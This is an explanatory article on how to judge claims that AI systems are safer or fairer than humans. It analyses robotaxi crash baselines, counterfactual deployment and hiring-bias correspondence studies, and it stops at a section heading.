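# Human baselines for claims that AI is safer or fairer than people

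## What a claim of "safer" or "fairer than humans" says

Developers, vendors and regulators often judge an AI system against a *human baseline*, a measured or assumed level of human performance. They do this wherever software takes over a task that people used to do, especially in driving, hiring and medicine. The comparison is reasonable in principle, because people also crash cars, misjudge applicants and miss diagnoses, and a system with faults can still be better than what it replaces. But "better than humans" means little unless the reader knows which humans are meant, what task they were doing, and what would have happened without the system.

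Two current claims, one about safety and one about fairness, show how much a headline figure can omit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Warden AI, which audits hiring software for bias, makes the fairness claim in its *State of AI Bias in TA Report 2025* (2025), where TA means talent acquisition, or recruiting. It gave AI tools an average fairness score of 0.94 and human recruiters 0.67, according to eCommerceNews Australia's *AI hiring tools judged fairer than humans, boosting diversity* (2025). The score resembles a ratio between two groups' success rates, so 1 would mean that both groups succeed at the same rate.

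Readers cannot tell from the 82% alone that the "average driver" is sometimes drunk, or from the 0.67 that Warden AI took it from a blend of earlier academic and industry studies and did not test recruiters alongside the tools.

### The five parts of a comparison

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends three questions for any claim about an AI system: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? When the claim compares AI with humans, the second question has five parts.

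| Part | Waymo's injury-crash figure | Warden AI's fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | All drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas | The people in earlier studies of human bias |
| Task and conditions | Driving on surface streets, without freeways | Hiring steps such as CV screening for the tools; for the humans, whatever task each study set |
| Outcome counted | Crashes that injure anyone, whoever is at fault | How evenly groups fare |
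| Exposure | Miles driven | Test samples for the tools; for the humans, the decisions in the earlier studies |
| Situation without the system | Average human drivers cover the same miles | People make the hiring decisions |

A comparison can fail on the first two parts alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, includes a checklist for human baselines that covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A doctor who answers written questions without colleagues or reference books is a weaker baseline than the same doctor at work.

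A comparison supports conclusions only about the outcome it measures. Fewer injury crashes need not mean fewer deaths, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It does report crashes with serious injury or death as one group, which gives some evidence about the most severe crashes.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity that a count of harms covers, such as miles driven or patients seen. Without it, the count is nearly useless, because a fleet that doubles its mileage at a constant crash rate will have twice the crashes. The choice of unit also affects the rate. Robotaxis drive some miles empty, on the way to a passenger or a charger. A service that drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger would have twice as many crashes per passenger mile as per mile driven. Whether the higher rate counts against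 the service depends on the comparison, since human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty miles and people in their own cars mostly do not.

The last part is the hardest to see in a published figure because it concerns events that never took place. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, observe that organisations often decide whether to deploy an AI system by comparing the decisions people make with it to those they would have made without it. For robotaxis, this comparison depends on what each ride replaces. If it replaces a drive by an average human, the risk of an injury crash per mile falls by about four fifths. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the ride puts one more car on the road.

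Waymo answers this worry by arguing that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but that does not follow from its own figures. At 18% of the human crash rate, more than five robotaxi miles carry the same risk as one human-driven mile, so where rides replace human driving, mileage could grow by much more than 80% before crashes increased. Rides that replace no driving add some risk from the first mile.

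### Which humans, or none

Six baselines cover most of the comparisons that people make:

- The *status-quo baseline* is people as they now perform on average, including the tired, drunk, careless and biased.
- The *careful-human baseline* is a competent, attentive and unimpaired person, whether measured, modelled or defined in law.
- The best expert is the top of the profession, for instance the most accurate quarter of clinicians.
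- The person replaced is the particular driver, recruiter or doctor whose work the system takes over, who may be better or worse than average.
- A human assisted by AI is someone who does the job with the system's help. This is the baseline to beat when the proposal is to remove the human altogether.
- No service at all is the baseline for people whom no human would have served.

The same AI system can pass or fail depending on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system decides on treatment for patients with a common complaint and gets it wrong for 8% of them, who either miss treatment they needed or get treatment they did not. The average clinician gets it wrong for 10%, and the best quarter of clinicians for 5%. Among people who get no care, 30% miss treatment they needed. The system passes against the average clinician, fails against the best quarter and passes easily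 against no care.

The system's effect depends on who uses it. For every 1,000 patients who would otherwise have seen an average clinician, it prevents 20 errors. For every 1,000 who would have seen one of the best, it causes 30 additional errors, and for every 1,000 who would have had no care, it prevents 220. The average benefit to one patient in the last group therefore offsets the average harm to about seven patients drawn away from the best clinicians. For any one patient, the relevant comparison is with the *replaced option*, which is what that patient would have had without the AI system, whether a person, another service or nothing.

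The choice of baseline often depends on what data are available. Waymo says it compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to know how they change the status quo, which is the usual first question about a new vehicle technology. It names other possible baselines, including unimpaired drivers and human ride-hailing drivers, but says that calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and good public mileage figures don't exist for either group. Blumenthal, in *Approaches to Assessing and Communicating About AV Safety*, rates comparison with human drivers as strong conceptually and weak functionally, which is about right.

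Regulators have set a higher standard than the average driver. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The January 2026 draft used the phrase "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An 82% reduction relative to all drivers is encouraging evidence but does not prove that a system meets that standard, because careful drivers also crash less than average.

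### Safety and fairness can part ways

A system is *safer* than a baseline if it causes less harm for the same exposure, with severe harms counting more than slight ones. *Fairness* concerns how much groups differ in the harm they suffer or in the benefits they receive, such as job interviews. A system can improve one while worsening the other, for example by reducing overall harm but widening the gap between groups.

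Suppose automated cars replace human drivers in a city with 100 road deaths a year, five of them children. Deaths fall to 60, but 15 of those are children. The roads are much safer overall, but three times as many children die. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses a similar example to argue against relying on totals, because the public would not accept a dramatic rise in schoolchildren's deaths even if other people's deaths fell by more. It calls this pattern a risk hot spot.

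A system can also close the gap between groups while performing worse for both. In another invented example, doctors miss 8% of skin cancers in light-skinned patients and 11% in dark-skinned ones, while a system misses 12% in both groups. Anyone who claims that a system is "fairer" should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the gap, and anyone who claims it is "safer" should break the total down by group.

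### Treatment and impact

Fairness has two common meanings, which American employment law distinguishes. *Disparate treatment* means that a trait such as race changes the decision, as when the same application succeeds under one name and fails under another. *Disparate impact* means that outcomes differ by group, whether or not anyone considered the trait. An employer who hires only nearby residents may treat every applicant alike and still turn away most members of a group that lives across town.

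The tests differ accordingly. To look for disparate treatment, one changes the trait, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the answer changes. To look for disparate impact, one compares selection rates. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant can prompt an investigation, though it does not by itself prove that the employer broke the law. (A presidential order of 2025 put legal liability for disparate impact under scrutiny, with unclear consequences so far.)

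A system can pass a test of whether its answers stay consistent when names and similar cues change, yet fail a test of whether outcomes are fair between groups. In Warden AI's audits, 95% of the tools passed the first test but only 85% met the thresholds for the second, eCommerceNews Australia reported. Software that never sees a name can pass the first test even more easily. The vendor pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games that contain no overt demographic information, and it adjusts its models to remove bias. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, nevertheless found disparate impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they examined, although the ratio across all positions was above 0.8.

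### Measuring both sides in the same way

Much of the evidence on human bias comes from *audit studies*, in which researchers send real decision-makers matched people or applications that differ in one trait and record how each one fares. A *correspondence study* is an audit study that uses written applications and signals the trait with a name or similar cue. For example, researchers might send employers two résumés of equal merit, one under a typically white name and one under a typically Black name, and count the replies. The *callback gap* is the difference between the two rates of positive response, in percentage points. Because the researchers made the applications equal, a consistent gap is evidence of disparate treatment.

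Figures comparing AI with humans are easy to misuse. In *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the vendor pymetrics asserts that "unlike humans, AI can be de-biased" and that its product satisfies the four-fifths rule, while résumé review passes only 74 applicants of color for every 100 white ones. The paper gives no source for the 74, but it cites a review of résumé studies in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, and 100 divided by 136 is about 0.74.

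If that is where the number comes from, the two figures measure different things. The human figure describes how recruiters respond to fictitious applicants whom researchers made equal, while the software's figure describes the pass rates of real applicants, who differ in experience, schooling and much else. Recruiters screening those same real applicants might have had a ratio above or below 0.74. Running a correspondence study on the software wouldn't solve this, because a game score carries no name for researchers to change. A fair test would need the pass rates of recruiters who screened the same applicants for the same jobs. Bommasani and colleagues also had no single alternative screening procedure to compare with the software, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

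American robotaxi operators must report even minor contact that causes damage, while most data on human crashes come from police reports. The federal road-safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so a raw comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo rightly adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes, but the adjustment uses a national estimate, and local reporting rates may differ.

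A mismatch of this kind does not show that the humans would have done better in a fair comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of natural language understanding (NLU) tests, found the comparisons between people and systems too unfair to show either that systems were superhuman or that humans were still ahead.

The cleanest way to compare people with software is to have both follow the same procedure and randomly assign cases to each. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes such an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant on the interview and a standardized test and made the hiring decision. Because assignment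 was random and human recruiters judged everyone, a difference in outcomes between applicants assigned to a human and those assigned to the AI can be attributed to the interviewer. The experiment compares only interviewers, however, because software made none of the hiring decisions.

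## Theory: comparing the world with the system and without it

### Two outcomes for every case

Random assignment is valuable because nobody can observe the same person both with the system and without it. An applicant interviewed by a voice AI was not also interviewed by a recruiter, and a passenger who took a robotaxi did not take the bus for the same trip.

Statisticians write the two halves as *potential outcomes*. For a case *i*, which might be a trip, a patient or a job application, let Y_i(1) be the harm if the system acts and Y_i(0) the harm if the replaced option acts. The system's effect on that case is the difference, and a negative number means less harm:

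effect on case *i* = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so researchers have to settle for an average:

average effect = E[Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)], over the cases the system will actually get

E stands for the average. The words after the comma matter as much as the symbols, because a system that does well on a test set may be used on quite different cases. *Counterfactual deployment* applies the same idea to everyone at once by comparing total harm in the world with the system in use to total harm in the same world without it. This includes harm to people who never use the system and harm in cases that exist only because of it.

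### When a difference in rates gives the right answer

Most published figures come from a shortcut, which is to take the system's harm rate on its own cases and subtract people's harm rate on theirs. Where people are the replaced option, the shortcut gives the average effect plus an error:

difference in rates = average effect + (people's rate on the system's cases − people's rate on their own cases)

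The bracket is zero if both sides face equally difficult cases. Suppose robotaxis have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and local drivers have 4, but the robotaxis keep to easy streets where those drivers would have had only 3. The robotaxis would appear to reduce injury crashes by 80%, when the real reduction is 73%. A similar difference in roads may affect the real figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones). The study had no mileage by speed limit, so it could not calculate how much the mix of roads matters. Court and loan records have a worse version of this problem, called *selective labels*, because they show outcomes for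 only some cases.

The shortcut also requires measuring harm the same way for the system and for people, or the stricter reporting rules for robotaxis will make them look worse than they are. Even when the cases and the measurement match, a rate doesn't account for the number of cases. A system that halves the harm per case and triples the number of cases increases total harm by half, unless the additional cases would have gone badly without it.

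The remaining assumption is that the system does not change what other people do. Statisticians include this in the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, which requires that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. It is a poor assumption for roads, because drivers react to each other. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites city-level research by Wang and colleagues (2024), which found that crashes among conventional cars increased as automated cars arrived. Wang's team attributed the increase to disruption by the automated cars and to other drivers taking more risks.

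While the fleet is small, a slight reaction from other drivers could cancel a large direct benefit. Suppose people in a city drive 1,000 million miles a year at 4 injury crashes per million, and robotaxis replace another 10 million miles of human driving at 0.8 per million. The robotaxis prevent 32 crashes. If everyone else's crash rate rises by just 1%, that adds 40 crashes, possibly none of which involve a robotaxi or appear in its operator's figures. The rate could equally fall, if slow and predictable cars calm the traffic behind them. Company crash records are not enough to determine whether it rises or falls.

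### Better at the task, less harmful, good enough to permit

Three questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one: whether a system is better than people at a task, whether deploying it reduces harm, and whether it is good enough to permit. Robotaxis may drive better than people and still increase crashes by adding traffic. The hypothetical treatment system described earlier was worse than the best clinicians but still helped people who had no other care.

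Evidence about harm is only one of the things regulators weigh when they decide whether to permit a system. They also consider liberty, convenience, who bears the risk and how sure they are of the figures. Motorcycles are legal, for example, although *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, says motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Regulators can also require a particular baseline. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, from Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns to reduce driving, recommends requiring robotaxi companies to compare themselves with professional drivers before they get a licence.

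### An invented robotaxi service

A hypothetical self-driving car service has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles. Average local drivers have 4, so the service has 80% fewer per mile. Public transport has 0.4 per million passenger miles.

Now suppose that 60% of the rides replace car trips, 20% replace transit and 20% are new trips that nobody would otherwise have made. All the rides are equally long, and for every mile with a passenger the cars drive another 0.4 miles empty. Per million passenger miles, the two worlds look like this:

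with the service: 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 injury crashes

without it: (0.6 × 4) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0) = 2.48 injury crashes

Deployment reduces harm by 55%. That is still a large benefit, but the number of crashes it prevents has fallen from 3.2 per million passenger miles to 1.36, well under half of what the per-mile figure suggests. The people who switched from transit are now in a riskier form of transport. (The new trips count as pure cost here because the calculation covers only crashes. Presumably the passengers had somewhere they wanted to go.)

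### What the rides really replace

The best survey evidence concerns Uber and Lyft, not robotaxis. *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,333 ride-hailing trips that Californians took in 2018 and 2019. Respondents said how they would have made each trip if ride-hailing services did not exist. Transit was the most common answer, at 30%, and 5.8% of the trips would not have happened. About 47% replaced transit, a shared car, walking or cycling, according to UC Davis' summary, *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options*. The remaining 47% or so replaced a taxi or the person's own car, or fell under a few other answers.

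The type of transport that ride-hailing replaced varied a great deal between travellers. In a separate analysis of commuters, Giller and colleagues found that people who usually drove alone would have used their own car for 38% of their ride-hailing trips and transit for 5%. Regular transit users would have used their own car for 7% and transit for 39%. The same robotaxi service could therefore do much more good in a suburb where most people drive than in a district where most take the bus.

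These percentages come from answers to a hypothetical question asked before the pandemic. They are shares of trips, but crash rates are calculated per mile. Longer rides were less likely to replace walking, cycling or transit, so the share of miles that replaced driving was probably higher. A robotaxi passenger today could also call an Uber, an option the survey question excluded.

It is still unclear whether robotaxis mainly take rides from Uber and Lyft. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* describes a University of Southern California survey in which 5% of Los Angeles County residents had taken a driverless car in the past year and 28% had used ride-hailing apps. App use had dropped slightly, and the survey's director wondered whether Waymo was the reason but did not know.

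Shen and colleagues come closest to an experiment. In May 2022 a Chinese ride-hailing platform introduced robotaxis in one district, at ordinary prices. Customers could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. If they requested both, the platform's matching system chose the car without regard to the customer. Shen and colleagues compared 5,813 people who got at least one robotaxi ride with 9,407 who requested one but never got it. After the launch, the first group's weekly rides rose 23.2% relative to the second's. Counting only rides from requests for a human driver alone, the relative increase was still 10.2%.

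Some of that increase may be rides that customers moved from competing platforms rather than new traffic. But the rise also appeared among customers who seemed to use only this platform, though Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have used other apps. The 23.2% figure may also be too high because customers who happened to need more rides after the launch made more requests, and so had more chances to be given a robotaxi. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional rides replaced a bus, a walk or a private car.

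American purchase data provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo's own app. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% in a year, close to the 13.2% fall among people who never tried Waymo, so their Waymo rides seem to have added to their Uber trips rather than replaced them. But these people chose to use Waymo and were already unusually heavy users. Something else, such as a new job across town, could have led them both to try the app and to take more rides.

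### Empty miles

The evidence on empty miles is much better, because California makes operators report their mileage. Abdelhalim (2026), *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the state between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for only 53.6% of those miles. That share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off.

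Waymo's cars drove about 0.87 empty miles for every mile with a passenger over the whole period, so the 40% in the invented example was generous. The gap is smaller when the comparison is with human ride-hailing. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile in California, while Uber, Lyft and similar services drove 0.49 in New York. The comparison was made by Hunter College and Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Streetsblog. If robotaxis replaced those services ride for ride, total mileage would rise by about 15%. Waymo replied that its empty share is falling and that its cars would be only a fraction of New York's fleet. Being a fraction of the fleet would limit the total effect on the city's traffic but would not change the effect of each ride.

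The invented crash rates give quite different results when combined with these figures:

| What the rides replace, and empty miles | Injury crashes with the service | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers only; no empty miles | 0.80 | 4.00 | −80% |
| Invented mix; 0.40 empty miles per passenger mile | 1.12 | 2.48 | −55% |
| Invented mix; 0.87 empty miles, as in California | 1.49 | 2.48 | −40% |
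| Mix from the California ride-hailing survey; 0.87 empty miles | 1.49 | 2.00 | −25% |
| Uber and Lyft only; 0.71 empty miles against 0.49 | 1.37 | 5.96 | −77% |

All the crash figures are per million passenger miles. The fourth row is pessimistic because it includes no risk from walking, cycling or getting a lift, and the last row is based on the assumption that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as anyone else. Every row also gives empty miles the same risk as occupied ones, though they are probably less dangerous. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they judged serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for an ordinary driver to report to police. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with people inside. They consider it reasonable to count having fewer people at risk as a benefit, but say that added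 traffic could reduce or reverse it.

The car's safety is the same in every row, so the range from 25% to 77% comes entirely from assumptions about what people would otherwise have done. Crashes don't increase in any row. With California's empty mileage, they would increase only if fewer than about 37% of passenger miles replaced driving and the rest were travel that would not otherwise have happened.

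### The case for not waiting

If a system is already safer than the average person, delaying its use seems to lead to avoidable deaths. RAND researchers developed this argument in two steps, starting with the problem of proving that a system is safer.

Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile carries a chance F of a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, that chance must fall to 5%, so

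n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

which comes to 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety for deaths and injuries before the public gets the cars.

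*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this approach ignores everything known about a car except its miles. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and safe driving adds to whatever confidence those precautions justify. The post still agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove. Fleets have also grown, and Waymo now has more than 3,500 cars. Miles therefore accumulate far faster, but through deployment, which the evidence was supposed to justify.

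In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves took the second step, modelling what happens if regulators wait. Their reasoning fits in one line:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automation × share of miles automated × safety gain per mile

Waiting sets the middle term to zero for years. Unless it makes one of the terms larger later on, the lost years never come back. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they ran. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the total is only 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario and in most of them in the near term.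 (Kalra's husband was running a self-driving company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that he and his employers had no influence on the work.)

The result depends largely on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If they improved as much through simulation or small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. It would still do some, because any gain per mile is better than none.

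But the safety gain has to be measured against what the car replaces. RAND modelled cars that people buy, which mostly replace the ones they used to drive. If the robotaxis in the invented service above were only 10% safer than average, injury crashes per million passenger miles would rise from 2.48 to 5.04. They would have to be about 56% safer per mile to break even. Being safer than the average driver is therefore a defensible threshold for a private car but a poor one for a taxi that takes passengers off trains.

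### A better human system

Critics reply that average driving is the wrong baseline, because a transport system run by people could be much safer. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues for spending on transit, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. In an interview that Pocket carried, the outgoing head of San Francisco's transit agency pointed out that speed governors could make ordinary cars drive slowly and steadily too, and that better regulation could do the same for taxis.

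Professional drivers may already be such a system. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claims that the city's for-hire vehicles are 14 times safer than its average driver. Compared with those vehicles, Waymo's cars nationwide had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but one and a half times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The higher rate of severe crashes deserves attention but little confidence, because Waymo has had few such crashes and the comparison sets its driving in other cities against taxi driving in New York. The fourteenfold figure is also hard to believe as a general measure of safety, because together with the 67% reduction it would make Waymo about 42 times safer than the average New York driver, far beyond anything Waymo has reported elsewhere.

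The best reply to this objection is that counterfactual deployment compares a system with what would happen without it, and a speed-governor law prevents crashes only if it passes. A reform that is coming belongs in the baseline. If governors cut the human rate in the invented example from 4 to 3, the benefit of the robotaxis falls from 55% to 40%, and the city would be better off with both. The objection succeeds where robotaxis compete with the alternative, for instance if they take fares from a bus network until it cuts services. The lost buses are then part of the system's effect. Even so, this supports setting conditions on robotaxis more than banning them. Open Plans itself suggests considering limits on them in dense areas with good transit. If the invented service carried only people who would otherwise have driven, it would reduce crashes by 72%.

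### Early harm and later adoption

RAND's arithmetic doesn't hold if early crashes turn the public against the technology and reduce later adoption. Kalra acknowledged to RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She said the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

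In the two RAND scenarios, an early launch saves more lives on average than a late one unless its risk of causing a backlash exceeds 47%. This assumes that a backlash would end automated driving until 2070, so that the early launch saved nobody, and that a late launch carries no such risk. A backlash that only delayed the cars to 2040 would have roughly the same result as the cautious policy, apart from the early crashes.

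So far the damage has fallen on companies more than on the technology. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise collapsed. In San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll by an advocacy group, found that strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%. The rest of the country may be less accepting. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports survey data in which more than 70% of American adults thought driverless cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure. Waymo's experience supports early deployment of a system that is *much* better than the average driver. It gives little support for launching one that is only 10% better, since such a car would have nearly as many fatal crashes as people do, and each would be publicly linked to a company.

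### Who gains and who loses

A system can reduce average harm while increasing harm to a great many people, for whom Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) is positive. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving, about 33,300 would have died, or 3,700 fewer. But machines and people fail in different situations, so most of those 33,300 might have been people who would have lived without automation.

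Nobody could know in advance who would live and who would die because of the switch to these cars. If the reduction in deaths is spread evenly, every road user starts the year with a 10% lower risk of dying on the road, and so has reason to accept the change. The objection that the cars sacrifice one group for another is strong only when the losers are predictable, as with cyclists who share the road with a system that handles bicycles badly, or residents of streets where empty cars circle. Drivers who lose their jobs are also predictable losers, and crash statistics don't include them. The Star reports a survey in which about 85% of adults expected job losses.

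The gains can also go to people with few alternatives. Giller and colleagues found that people without a household car and people from ethnic minorities were the least likely to say they would cancel a trip if ride-hailing disappeared, which suggests they use it for journeys they have to make. Keeping robotaxis out of a city to protect its bus passengers could leave some of them with a worse journey.

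If a system would predictably make any group of road users worse off, a regulator can protect that group by refusing the system. There is not yet enough data to apply this rule to cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three police-reportable Waymo crashes with bicycles through 2024. From these, they estimated a crash rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the margin of error runs from 62% lower to more than three and a half times as high.

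## Field experiments that measure human bias

To show that an AI system treats a group better or worse than people do, researchers must first measure how people treat that group. Employers' records are poor evidence, because two applicants who look alike to a researcher may have looked different to the employer. In a correspondence study, researchers avoid this problem by inventing the applicants, so they control everything the employer sees.

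### How a correspondence study works

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), ran the best-known one. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago, in five steps:

1. They built the applications from real résumés on job-search websites. They removed the owners' names and swapped in schools and employers from the other city, then sorted the results into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool.
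2. They chose names that were far more common in one racial group, using Massachusetts birth certificates, and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but did not strike many people that way.
3. They assigned the names at random. Most advertisements got four résumés, two from each pool, and within each pool a random draw decided which résumé carried the Black name.
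4. They sent the résumés and waited for employers to leave a voicemail or write an email.
5. They counted the responses for each group and compared the rates.

"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004) describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second, or about 235 applicants against 157.

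callback gap = 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percentage points

The white names therefore received 50% more callbacks, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of work experience. To see how far chance could have moved the gap, one calculates its standard error from the two callback rates (p₁ and p₂) and the number of résumés in each group (n₁ and n₂):

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 0.78 points

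The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus about two standard errors, so it runs from 1.7 to 4.7 points. The formula assumes that callbacks are independent, which is not quite true when one employer receives four résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the gap was still statistically significant after allowing for this.

The average is informative, but researchers can learn almost nothing about an employer from its response to a single advertisement's applicants. Five employers in six called nobody. Of the 220 that called someone, 111 favoured the white names, 46 favoured the Black names and 63 treated them equally. An employer with only one interview slot has to choose one applicant over the others, so many of those 157 unequal decisions could be due to chance. To measure a particular employer's bias, researchers have to send it many applications.

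### The largest American study, and its disputed number

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters tested for racial bias in hiring at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each job in a different county. They usually sent eight applications per job over several days, in pairs with one Black and one white name. They sent more than 83,000 applications in total and counted any contact from the employer within 30 days.

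Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustments for region, timing and the other details that the researchers varied, the gap was 2.05 percentage points, which the paper rounds to 2.1, with a standard error of 0.17. Treating the applications as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 0.30, so sending both kinds of name to the same jobs made the estimate more precise.

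*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a smaller gap of 1.6 points, which it describes as adjusted for employer and occupation. That adjustment is unlikely to explain the difference from 2.1 points. Every job got Black and white names in nearly equal numbers, so comparing applicants within the same employer and occupation should barely change the gap. A late revision doesn't explain the difference either, since the working paper by Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) already reported 2.1 points.

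The published paper uses 1.6 for other quantities, including the approximate gap for a man under 40 whose résumé lists no degree, club or pronouns, and an estimate of how much the gap varies between companies. Gao and colleagues may have used one of these by mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gap, about 1.7 to 2.4 points, excludes 1.6.

Gao and colleagues gave similar applications to language models and reported that the oldest model's gap, 2.12 points, was larger than the human gap. Correcting the human figure by half a point makes the two gaps about equal.

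### Points, ratios and what the average study finds

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters more. The gap in the 2022 study by Kline and colleagues is two thirds the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's in percentage points, but less than a fifth of the size proportionally (9% more contacts for white names, against 50%). The proportional gap is so much smaller because employers in the later study contacted applicants of both races much more often. Kline and colleagues compare their result with two other recent experiments, by Nunley and colleagues (2015) and Agan and Starr (2018), and with a 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues.

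| Study | Callback gap, in points | Extra callbacks for white names | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Quillian and colleagues (pooled) | – | 36% | 0.74 |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 | 23% | 0.81 |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2.6 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.1 | 9% | 0.92 |

The last column takes the same form as the impact ratio from employment law, and a vendor could choose almost any human baseline from it. Pymetrics may have taken its figure of 74 for résumé review from the pooled estimate. Using the largest American study would have raised it to 92. Warden AI's blended figure of 0.67 for human recruiters happens to equal the ratio in the 2004 study. A ratio of 0.85 for software is higher than the human baseline in the first three rows, equal to the fourth and lower than the fifth.

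More recent meta-analyses cover more countries and more kinds of discrimination. Quillian and Lee (2023) pooled 90 field experiments from six Western countries, with more than 170,000 applications, and found that discrimination had mostly stayed level or risen slightly over the decades. The exception was France, where it fell from a very high level. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2023) reviewed nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. They, however, found that ethnic discrimination had declined in Europe, so the trend there remains uncertain. They also found that employers treated disabled and older applicants about as badly as ethnic minorities, which is a reason not to judge a hiring tool's fairness on race and sex alone.

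### A few employers account for much of the gap

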